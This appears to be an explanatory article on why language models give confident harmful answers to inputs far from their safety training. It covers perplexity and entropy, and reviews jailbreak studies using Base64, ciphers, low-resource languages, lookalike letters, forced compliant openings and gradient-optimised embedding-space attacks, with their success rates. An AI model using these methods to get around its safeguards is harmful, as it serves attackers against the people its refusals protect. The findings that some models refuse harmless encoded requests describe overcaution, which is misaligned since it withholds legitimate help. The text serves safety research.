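# Confident harmful outputs from language models on inputs far from their safety training

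## What confidence, harm and distance from safety training mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. But a model that refuses a request in plain English sometimes answers the same request in another form, and its answer can be fluent and, judging by the model's own probabilities, confident.

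A common explanation for confident harmful outputs is that the inputs lie far from anything the safety training covered. This may well be right, but it is hard to test while its terms are loosely defined. Researchers use "confident" for at least four different quantities and "far" for at least three different situations, and whether an answer counts as harmful depends on who or what labels it.

### From next-token prediction to refusal

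*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" a much higher probability than "refrigerator". In practice the units are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* calls the token's embedding. Tokens with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. From the sequence of vectors, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

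A language model acquires its abilities in pretraining, when developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. That objective doesn't favour refusal. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in safety training, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) describe an openly documented example in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with a billion weights on example conversations, some from public safety datasets. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the answer that annotators or other models prefer, relative to the one they reject.

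Both steps only change probabilities. A refusal is an answer like any other, and safety training has made it highly probable after certain kinds of request. The model may still be able to produce the harmful answer, and the refusal may become less probable when the request looks different.

### Four things called confidence

Token confidence is how much probability the model gives to the words it produces. Suppose the model produces an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already in place:

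p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The product can only shrink as the answer grows, so any long answer looks improbable. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) = p(y | x)^(−1/T)

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model gave every token a probability of 1. Jurafsky and Martin also interpret perplexity as an average number of choices. For example, a model that treats three words as equally likely has a perplexity of 3 on any text made up of those words.

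A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.62, the product of the four. Its perplexity is 0.62 to the power of −1/4, or about 1.13. This is close to the minimum of 1, but the model would still give some other answer about 38% of the time. A hundred-token answer with the same perplexity has a probability of only about five in a million. Neither perplexity nor probability measures safety, since the calculation would be the same whether the tokens belonged to a refusal, a cake recipe or a threat.

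Entropy is the other common measure of token confidence. Perplexity depends only on the tokens that appear in the text, whereas entropy depends on how the model spreads its probability over all the tokens that could have appeared. At position t, with v running over the vocabulary, it is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, average this entropy over the T positions of an answer and treat a low average as high confidence. Average entropy and perplexity often rise and fall together, and for text sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, the average negative log-probability equals the average entropy in expectation. But the two measures can differ. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If it spreads the same 0.1 evenly over a thousand rivals,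 the entropy rises to about 1.02, although the leading token is just as probable. And if the text contains the single rival from the first case, that token adds heavily to the perplexity, while the entropy at its position stays at 0.33. This difference matters when an attacker, rather than the model, has chosen part of the text.

Low perplexity does not guarantee that a model gets even a simple task right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The theorem covers a wide class of transformers, the standard design for language models, under greedy decoding. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with certainty, then there are other strings that it fails to copy, even though the perplexity of the correct copy approaches 1 as those strings get longer.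 This happens because perplexity averages over tokens. A string of zeros that ends in a one differs from a string of only zeros in a single place, and one badly predicted token among thousands barely changes the average. The paper reports the expected pattern, with some noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. It studies correctness rather than harm, but a long harmful answer can likewise have low perplexity even if the model gave very little probability to the one token that made the answer harmful.

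The harmful probability mass of a prompt is the total probability that the model gives to harmful answers to it. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a model may refuse when someone samples an answer and still give substantial probability to harmful ones. This mass may be spread over a great many answers, each very improbable.

The reverse is also possible. Imagine a harmful answer of a hundred tokens whose first token has a probability of 0.001, because the model nearly always opens with a refusal, and whose other 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each. Its perplexity is about 1.08, lower than in the four-token example. But the model would produce this answer only about once in 2,700 attempts, and if no other harmful answer is likely, the harmful probability mass is tiny. The model is confident in the answer once it has begun, but not before.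 A good deal of the apparent disagreement about confident harmful outputs may arise because studies differ in which of these two kinds of confidence they measure.

Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked, as in "I am 80% sure". In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, and that users see only the text. Either measure can be well calibrated while the other is not. A measure is well calibrated if a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback tend to damage calibration even when accuracy improves. They checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, and none reported calibration.

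Evidence on whether stated confidence or token confidence is the better signal is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favour each, and its own experiments suggest that which does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same. The case against stated confidence is stronger for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when simply asked for a percentage, gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. The mismatch may arise inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy along one direction in the models' internal activity and stated confidence along another, and the two are almost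 perpendicular (their cosine similarity is below 0.04, where 0 is perpendicular). Even if stated confidence reliably showed whether an answer is right, it would not show whether the answer is harmful, since a correct answer to a harmful request is still harmful.

A judge is a model or rule that labels an answer harmful or harmless. If the judge is a model, it can attach a probability to its label, but this is separate from the confidence of the model that wrote the answer. The judge may give a probability of 0.99 even when the other model had low confidence in every token. The judge's probability can also be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers often rely on model judges without checking their calibration, and that a miscalibrated judge biases the results that depend on it.

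### Three ways of being far from safety training

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those that a given stage of training covered. Here the stage is safety training, though such an input may still be familiar from pretraining. Researchers describe at least three situations in which a model is far from its safety training.

An input may be far from safety training because its form is unusual. An attacker can rewrite a harmful request in a code such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, or translate it into a language with little written material online. The tokens are all in the model's ordinary vocabulary, and pretraining may have included plenty of similar text. One explanation for the model's harmful answers is that safety training lacked examples of refusing requests in these forms.

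Each token in a model's vocabulary corresponds to a point in the embedding space, and any text a user types is converted to a sequence of these points. Someone who has the model's weights can instead input any vector, including one that matches no token. Such an input is far from both the pretraining text and the safety training data, because no written text could have produced it.

An input can be far from safety training because of how the answer begins. A model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far, so the first few words of an answer are part of the input for the rest. If safety training included only refusals that begin with the first word, it contained no examples of how to continue an answer that has already begun to comply. The combination of such an opening with a plain English request is then unfamiliar, even if the safety data covered that kind of request many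 times.

It is hard to tell how far a given input is from a model's safety training, because developers seldom publish their safety data. Researchers therefore usually infer the distance from how the input looks or from the model's failure on it. Inferring distance from failure risks circular reasoning, because researchers can't then use the distance to explain the same failure.

The study by Chang and colleagues is an exception because they knew exactly which safety data their models had seen. Some benchmark prompts appeared in that data, and the team removed them using a test for shared eight-token sequences. The test catches copied wording but doesn't measure how far the remaining prompts are from the safety data, so even this study measures distance only coarsely.

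Their main result also shows that distance from the safety training data cannot fully explain which harmful prompts a model fails to refuse. They gave 3,212 disguised harmful prompts to 150 models, drew 20 answers from each model to each prompt, and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts. Two models built on the same pretrained model, differing only in the order of their later training examples, correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining runs used the same data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Both models in such a pair had the same safety data, so each prompt was equally far from it for both, and distance cannot explain why they failed on noticeably different prompts. It could still explain much of the pattern they share, since 0.811 is a high correlation. The models have at most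 a billion weights, and whether the same holds for much larger ones is an open question.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most studies of these failures report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge labels harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that this rate counts requests, not attempts. If an attack may try K times, one success is usually enough. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the paper's example, an attack drew 392 answers per request, which turns a 1% chance of success on each draw into a 98% chance overall. A model that refuses 99% of the time can therefore still have a near-perfect attack success rate.

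The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends as much on the judge as on the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and applied different judges to the answers of three models. The success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model was instructed to check for refusal, detail and persuasiveness. The team read 50 of the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 were the request translated back into English. Such answers are not harmful, though they may well have high token confidence.

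Repeated sampling can produce harmful answers even when the request is not disguised. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, a hundred times each. The language-model judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers per request from the chat version of the same model and reached 83%. An earlier study had counted successes on 31% of the same prompts after a single draw. Chouldechova and colleagues consider many of those prompts harmless, so both figures probably overstate the danger. They also used a temperature of 2.0, which flattens the model's probabilities before each draw and makes improbable tokens far more likely to be chosen. Many of the successful answers therefore probably had a low probability under the unaltered model.

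## Harmful requests in codes, ciphers and less common languages

Models have sometimes refused a harmful request in plain English but answered the same request in Base64 or Zulu. The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training can fail through mismatched generalisation or competing objectives.

### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

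Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples than pretraining, which includes text in many languages and encodings. A model may learn to read Base64 in pretraining and to follow instructions in later training, so it may also follow instructions written in Base64. If refusal doesn't carry over to Base64 as well, the model answers a harmful request as it would any other Base64 request.

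This explanation holds only if the model understands the input, its safety training did not cover similar inputs, and refusal generalises less widely than ability. Wei and colleagues could check whether a model understood Base64, but not what its safety training covered. They thought the training probably contained nothing as unnatural as Base64 requests, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect.

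Competing objectives can produce a harmful answer even when the input is familiar. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to open with an enthusiastic phrase that refusals rarely follow in ordinary text. In tests by Wei and colleagues, this worked on 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!".

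The two explanations suggest different remedies. Broader safety data might fix mismatched generalisation, though Wei and colleagues argue that larger models alone would not. They doubt that more data or larger models would fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards.

### The 2023 tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the two developers' own tests. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

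When Wei and colleagues encoded the request in Base64 and asked for the answer in Base64 too, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain English. Most of the effect disappeared when only the request was in Base64, so the experiment supports mismatched generalisation less strongly than those rates suggest. With only the request encoded, the rates were 9% for GPT-4 (three of 32 requests) and 0% for Claude. Another variant, which the paper labels "raw", reached 16% and 3%. With so few requests, the difference between GPT-4's three successes and its single success in plain English could be chance. Wei and colleagues still consider the encoded request more important than the encoded answer. But they also infer from the higher rates with encoded answers that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses,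 so much of the full attack's success may come from the unfamiliar opening of the answer.

There is clearer evidence that a model must be able to read the encoding for the attack to work. Under the full Base64 attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, gave unclear answers to 91% of the requests, while GPT-4 gave none. With ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4's answers were unclear 62% of the time and Claude's 91%. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable, because it can understand harmful requests in more forms. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

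The researchers' most successful single attack combined Base64 with instructions that exploit competing objectives, so its success rates don't isolate the effect of mismatched generalisation. It got GPT-4 to give on-topic answers to 94% of the requests and Claude to answer 81%, and it did about as well on another 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing it. All three models are more than three years old, so none of these rates is a guide to current systems.

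### How the explanation has fared

Two years later, the explanation was still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent and says the reasons safeguards fail under some attacks are insufficiently understood.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that refusal might generalise poorly because models learn it as a narrow special case and not as a broad ability. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safe answer suited to each prompt. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps it reproduced either almost word for word, even on harmful prompts held out of training. So a model can learn to refuse without learning much about why a request is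 harmful. This shallow habit spread easily to new prompts of a similar kind, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also spread to prompts in Base64.

Shida, Imai and Kansa claim more direct support in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026). They tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on 70 harmful requests in seven categories, combining several ways of framing a request that they say each have limited effect alone. The reported success rate was 14.3% for one framing alone and 71.4% for the full combination. They conclude that safety training taught the model to resist individual patterns and that this resistance did not extend to combinations.

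This is weak evidence for mismatched generalisation. The two rates correspond to success in one and five of the seven categories, a coarse measure, and the comparison includes only one framing on its own. The combinations also didn't depend on codes or translation. Some of the framings appealed to education or professional expertise, and Shida and colleagues give appeals to education as an example of competing objectives. They also suggest that the combinations overload the model's reasoning, which would be a third explanation. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and without the safety data nobody can tell whether the combinations were unfamiliar.

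An attack using a translated request may fail only because the model didn't understand it. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports lower attack success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in the other languages tested. Success correlated at 0.87 with BERTScore, a measure of translation quality, and the paper attributes the low rates to poor machine translation rather than better safety. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found little difference between machine-translated prompts, which led to unsafe answers 11.15% of the time, and human translations, which did so 10.19% of the time. That comparison didn't involve deliberate attacks, so the two results may be compatible.

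Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the scoring rules differ. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), a reply that the model doesn't understand the language counts as a refusal, whereas Wei and colleagues would label it unclear. Selection also affects some rates. The low-resource-language attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used four languages for each request and kept the highest-scoring answer, which raises the success rate just as repeated attempts do.

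### What harmless requests reveal

Most studies of encoded requests send only harmful ones. If a model refuses 99% of them, it may have decoded each request and recognised the harm, or it may refuse all requests in that encoding, including harmless ones. Both explanations fit the same refusal rate, so sending more harmful requests won't show which is right. Researchers can find out by sending harmless requests in the same encoding, because a model that recognises harm should answer most of them.

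Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this test. They call the quantity of interest the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme. Without the pairing, a model could score well by reacting to the topic alone.

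The team tested four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the main condition, they replaced Latin letters with near-identical Cyrillic ones and placed the result in a short template introducing the text as encoded. Of the several other encodings they tried, only the mathematical bold alphabet gave usable results on more than one model. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused, in that order.

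| Model | Plain text | Lookalike letters | Mathematical bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 99 / 99 | 59 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 91 / 30 | 86 / 9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 93 / 48 | 44 / 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 91 / 63 | 100 / 100 |

With lookalike letters, all four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests, so a benchmark of only these requests would rate them as nearly equal and very safe. But Llama refused harmless requests just as often, so its harm gap fell from 0.82 in plain text to zero, while Qwen kept a gap of 0.61. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode the lookalike text, all four usually could, including Llama, and they decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well. Mistral, by contrast, could not read mathematical bold at all and refused everything written in it.

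The template that announced an encoding was sometimes responsible, rather than the encoding itself. When Zhang and colleagues also sent ordinary, unencoded requests inside that template, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. The template accounted for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in Llama's harm gap in this run, and for most of the drop in Tülu's. It had little effect on Qwen, whose drop came from the changed letters. Anyone who compared only plain and encoded requests would attribute all of these drops to the encoding.

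These results only partly fit the mismatched generalisation explanation, which predicts that a model will refuse harmful requests less often when it can read them but its safety training didn't cover their form. Mathematical bold reduced Tülu's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 44%, and reduced Llama's by less. But lookalike letters raised Mistral's from 38% to 91%. An unfamiliar form can evidently make a model refuse too little or too much, and distance from safety training alone doesn't predict which. The explanation would fit the data better if it said that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests fails to generalise, but it would then no longer predict that the model will comply.

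Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through the three stages of its published training recipe: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with lookalike letters. Training therefore improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as much for encoded requests as for plain ones, so the difference between the two harm gaps barely changed (0.35 at the start and 0.34 at the end). The refusal rate on harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Taken alone, that rate would hide the improvement or suggest a slight decline in safety.

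These results are tentative because the comparison across all four models rests on one encoding, and the team chose its thresholds on the same 200 requests that it used for the results. The judge, a language model, also had instructions to count replies as refusals if they merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. When two other models relabelled a sample, they classed 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance. The team discarded encodings for which repeated text distorted the harm gap, and the lookalike letters passed this check, but irrelevant replies remain in the count. Some apparent excessive caution may therefore be confusion. The study also can't show how many of the non-refusals contained harmful content, because Zhang and colleagues withheld their attack success rates after finding that the judge used for those rates was unreliable.

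Few papers on attacks that transform the input have tested harmless requests as a control. Zhang and colleagues examined eleven such papers and found that nine used no harmless requests. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless prompt, which Claude v1.3 refused under some role-play attacks. Of the eleven, only a 2025 paper by Handa and colleagues enciphered a set of harmless requests and reported how often models wrongly flagged them as unsafe. The rate was as high as 40%.

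### Compliance and competence

A model that doesn't refuse an encoded request may still give a useless answer. Wei and colleagues had the impression that successful attacks often produced informative and accurate text, but they labelled only whether an answer was on topic. Later work has tried to score quality too. The grading instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) call for a heavy penalty on any long, unreadable string that probably comes from a failed attempt at Base64.

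Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that fine-tuned models' answers involving ciphers or less common languages often scored much lower for quality than one would expect from the models' refusal rates. Their score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, but not whether it is correct. They attribute the low scores to the encodings and languages themselves, and warn that the danger may grow as models become more fluent in them.

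Correctness is difficult to check for harmful requests, because few people have the expertise and nobody should test the instructions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then attacking those refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

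jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

One of the eight attacks translated the questions into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 44.5% of the hardest competition problems in the test. Translation reduced that accuracy by more than 40%, to below about 27%. Accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

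Some other attacks got past the refusals with almost no loss of accuracy, so the refusal training hadn't destroyed the model's mathematical ability. How often an attack obtained an answer had no clear relation to how accurate the answers were. But the original accuracy was measured on questions in English, so the loss under translation probably has more to do with the model being worse at mathematics in the other languages than with evading a refusal. Either way, the attacker is more likely to get a wrong answer. The study did not include ciphers, and translation may harm answers to mathematics problems more than it harms, say, a threatening letter.

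### The missing measurement of confidence

These studies show models failing on inputs that are probably far from their safety training, but none reports how confident the models were in their harmful answers. Wei et al., Zhang et al. and Shida et al. measured whether models complied or refused, Nikolić et al. measured accuracy, and Murphy et al. scored the quality of answers. In one of their framings, Shida et al. did ask the model to rate its own confidence, but the paper doesn't analyse the ratings.

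The decoding settings don't show how confident the models were. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of zero in their main tests, and Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so in both studies the models chose the most probable token at each step. That token could have had a probability of 0.99, or of only 0.2 if every other token was less likely.

Anyone with the weights could compute the perplexity of the answers from Zhang's four models, but comparing plain and encoded answers would need care because unusual characters often split a word into more tokens. Zhang and colleagues found about four times as many tokens per character with lookalike letters. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.5. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 2. If the encoded word takes four tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.5 and makes the other three certain, the perplexity is only about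 1.19. The encoded answer would look more confident by the usual measure, even though the model gives the word the same probability in both cases.

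## Embedding-space attacks and the perplexity of the answers they produce

Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues attacked models with input vectors that match no token. The models' answers had lower perplexity than the answers they gave without the attack. This result comes closer to measuring models' confidence in their harmful answers than the studies of encoded requests did. It may be the most direct evidence that a model can be confident in a harmful answer to an input far from its safety training, but the measurement has several gaps.

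### How the attack works

With access to the weights, an attacker can input any vector, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, used this freedom to make a model comply with harmful requests. The weights stay fixed throughout. The attacker picks the opening words of a compliant answer, adds some free vectors to the request and adjusts them until that opening becomes probable. If x is the request, v the free vectors and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the opening, the attacker tries to find the v that minimises

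L(v) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The search uses gradient descent, as model training does, but it changes the input instead of the model's weights. At each step the attacker computes whether slightly increasing each coordinate of v would raise or lower L, then moves every coordinate a little in the direction that lowers L. L contains nothing about harm, so the same search could make a model open with almost any phrase. L also contains no penalty for moving away from the embeddings of real tokens. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on that distance because they were interested in the worst case.

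The attack minimizes L, the total cross-entropy loss over the T tokens of the opening. L divided by T is the logarithm of the opening's perplexity, so the attack lowers that perplexity by design, and high confidence in those words would be unsurprising. The model's confidence in the words after the opening is more informative, because the search has no target for them. Schwinn and colleagues rely on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun to produce the rest of the answer.

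A harmless toy model shows how free vectors can do what tokens can't. Suppose the model answers a request for a pancake recipe with either "Sure" or "No", and one extra input vector (a, b) determines the odds:

log( p(Sure) / p(No) ) = a + 2b − 4

The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The best token for the attacker is (1, 1), which gives "Sure" a probability of 27%. But an attacker who increases both coordinates from there can raise the probability to 88% at (2, 2) and 99.3% at (3, 3). No token lies at (3, 3), so if the attacker has to turn the vector back into text, the nearest token is (1, 1) and the probability drops back to 27%.

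Real attacks behave similarly. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing the vectors with the nearest token embeddings does not produce an effective attack.

No text could have produced the vectors, but it is unclear how far they are from real tokens in the embedding space. The 2023 paper describes them as out-of-distribution embeddings that do not correspond to words, but this is true of almost every point in the space, including points very close to a token. The 2024 paper plots the size of the change only for a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and doesn't compare it with the typical gap between tokens.

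### Success rates

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues reported that the attack made the chat version of Llama 2 7B produce the chosen opening for every request in a public set of harmful instructions, taking about nine steps on average. *Soft Prompt Threats* covers more models and also evaluates the rest of the answer. Its tests differ between the February 2024 preprint and the conference paper from later that year.

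For the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues attacked four models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2 chat, Mistral 7B, the chat model Vicuna, and LlamaGuard, which flags harmful text. They used 520 instructions from the same public set. They searched either for new vectors for each instruction (an individual attack) or for one set that worked across many instructions (a universal attack), which they could then try on instructions the search had not used.

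They generated answers at twenty points during each search. They counted the attack as a cumulative success if at least one of these answers contained no stock refusal phrase. The table shows the cumulative success rates of the individual attacks, in percent.

| Model | 1 free vector | 5 free vectors | 20 free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| LlamaGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
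| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Vicuna | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |

In their preprint, Schwinn and colleagues summarise these results as 100% for every model except Vicuna, which reached 99.4% with one vector. These figures come from the best column for each model and depend on the repeated chances. When they counted only the first point at which Llama 2 produced the chosen opening, the success rate with twenty vectors was 68.5% instead of 100%.

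The refusal-phrase rule may have caused some false failures too. Most of the attacks on Mistral failed on the same twelve instructions. Eleven mention illegal drugs, and the twelfth is about how to evade taxes legally, so all twelve contain the letters "legal". If one of the refusal phrases did as well, the rule would have counted any answer that repeated the word as a refusal, however harmful. This is a guess, since the preprint gives only a few of the phrases. But twelve out of 520 is 2.3%, and the universal attacks on Mistral fell short of 100% by the same amount.

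Schwinn and colleagues also compared a universal attack on Llama 2 with fine-tuning, the more familiar way to remove a model's safety training. They used a quarter of the instructions for the search and tested on the rest. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen instructions after 90 steps, and the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8%. The attack's advantage depends on when the search stops, because by the end universal attacks of this kind succeeded on at most 89.7%.

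For the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues replaced the refusal-phrase rule with a judge model and took their requests from HarmBench, another public test set. Individual attacks again had a cumulative success rate of 100% on every model, including two that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. The universal attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 91.6% of unseen requests. The comparison figure for fine-tuning is still 88.8%, which is odd because both the requests and the scoring had changed.

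All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks require access to the weights, so the rates can't be applied to the commercial systems of 2026. The results do show that safety training had not removed these models' ability to produce compliant answers, and that a short search could find inputs that produced them.

### Lower perplexity and higher toxicity

A high success rate would mean little if the attack reduced the answers to gibberish. Schwinn and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers to the harmful instructions with and without the attack. They measured each answer's perplexity and used the classifier toxic-bert to score its toxicity from 0 to 1.

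The researchers were surprised to find that answers produced under attack had lower perplexity on all four models, with the largest difference for Mistral. Toxicity was significantly higher under attack for Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not for Vicuna (p = 0.73). The evidence is far stronger for Llama 2 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁴) than for Mistral (p = 0.0066). If the Mistral p-value isn't already corrected for the five tests, the corrected value is about 0.03. The conference version drops LlamaGuard and repeats the test statistics for the other models, so it isn't an independent replication.

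The significance tests cover only toxicity. For perplexity, both versions show box plots and report the direction of the difference, but include no test or table of averages. A reader can tell that the typical attacked answer had lower perplexity, but not precisely how much lower.

Two of the four models are also poor evidence about safety training. The Mistral checkpoint is the pretrained version, not the one its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions. It had no safety training, yet it showed the largest drop in perplexity. A simpler explanation is that a pretrained model may ramble when it receives a bare instruction, and the opening of a compliant answer gives it a clear format to continue. Meta trained LlamaGuard to label text as safe or unsafe, so its ordinary output is hardly comparable with a conversational answer. Of the other two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, only Llama 2 combined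 lower perplexity with significantly higher toxicity.

Toxicity scores are an imperfect measure of harm. Schwinn and colleagues note that toxic-bert responds mainly to explicit language and often missed subtler toxicity in their experiments. It might score polite, well-organised instructions for fraud lower than an insulting but useless answer. The lack of a significant difference for Vicuna therefore doesn't show that its answers under attack were harmless.

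The preprint also links toxicity to the attack's objective. For a universal attack on Llama 2, the number of toxic answers was higher where L was lower, as one would expect if a more probable opening led to more harmful text. However, the plot shows only the number of toxic answers in each range of L, not the total number of answers. If most of the attacks ended with a low L, most of the toxic answers would appear there even if the proportion of toxic answers were the same in every range.

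### Which model computed the perplexity

An answer's perplexity depends on the model that computes it and on the input that precedes the answer. Measuring a model's confidence in its own answer requires computing perplexity with that same model and the full original input, including the free vectors.

Schwinn and colleagues write that they computed perplexity with "the respective base model". This could mean the attacked model itself or the pretrained model from which developers made the chat model, and researchers often use "base model" in the second sense. They add that they scored only the generated response, excluding the instruction, the attack and the opening. Neither these descriptions nor the appendix specifies which model they used or whether the excluded parts were still in the context.

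The choice of scoring model could reverse the result. Suppose a chat model gives each token of a typical refusal a probability of 0.95 and each token of an attacked answer 0.7. The refusal has a perplexity of 1.05 and the attacked answer 1.43, so the chat model is more confident in the refusal. If the pretrained model, whose training data contains few refusals but many how-to guides, gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the perplexities are 3.33 and 2, and the attacked answer appears more confident. The second calculation measures how much an answer resembles ordinary text from the pretraining data. This is a reasonable way to check quality, which was the purpose of the measurement, but it doesn't measure the chat model's confidence in its tokens.

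Another problem is that most of the plotted perplexity values are below 1, the lowest possible perplexity, and Schwinn and colleagues select some example answers by requiring a perplexity below 0.5. They may have plotted the average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In that case, a value of 0.5 would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.65. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values, so the attacked answers would still have the lower perplexity. But this is an inference, and if the low values have some other cause, the comparison might not hold.

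### Other reasons for low perplexity

Lower perplexity would not show that distance from safety training had made the attacked models confident, even if they scored their own answers with the free vectors in place, because the answers with and without the attack differ in several other ways.

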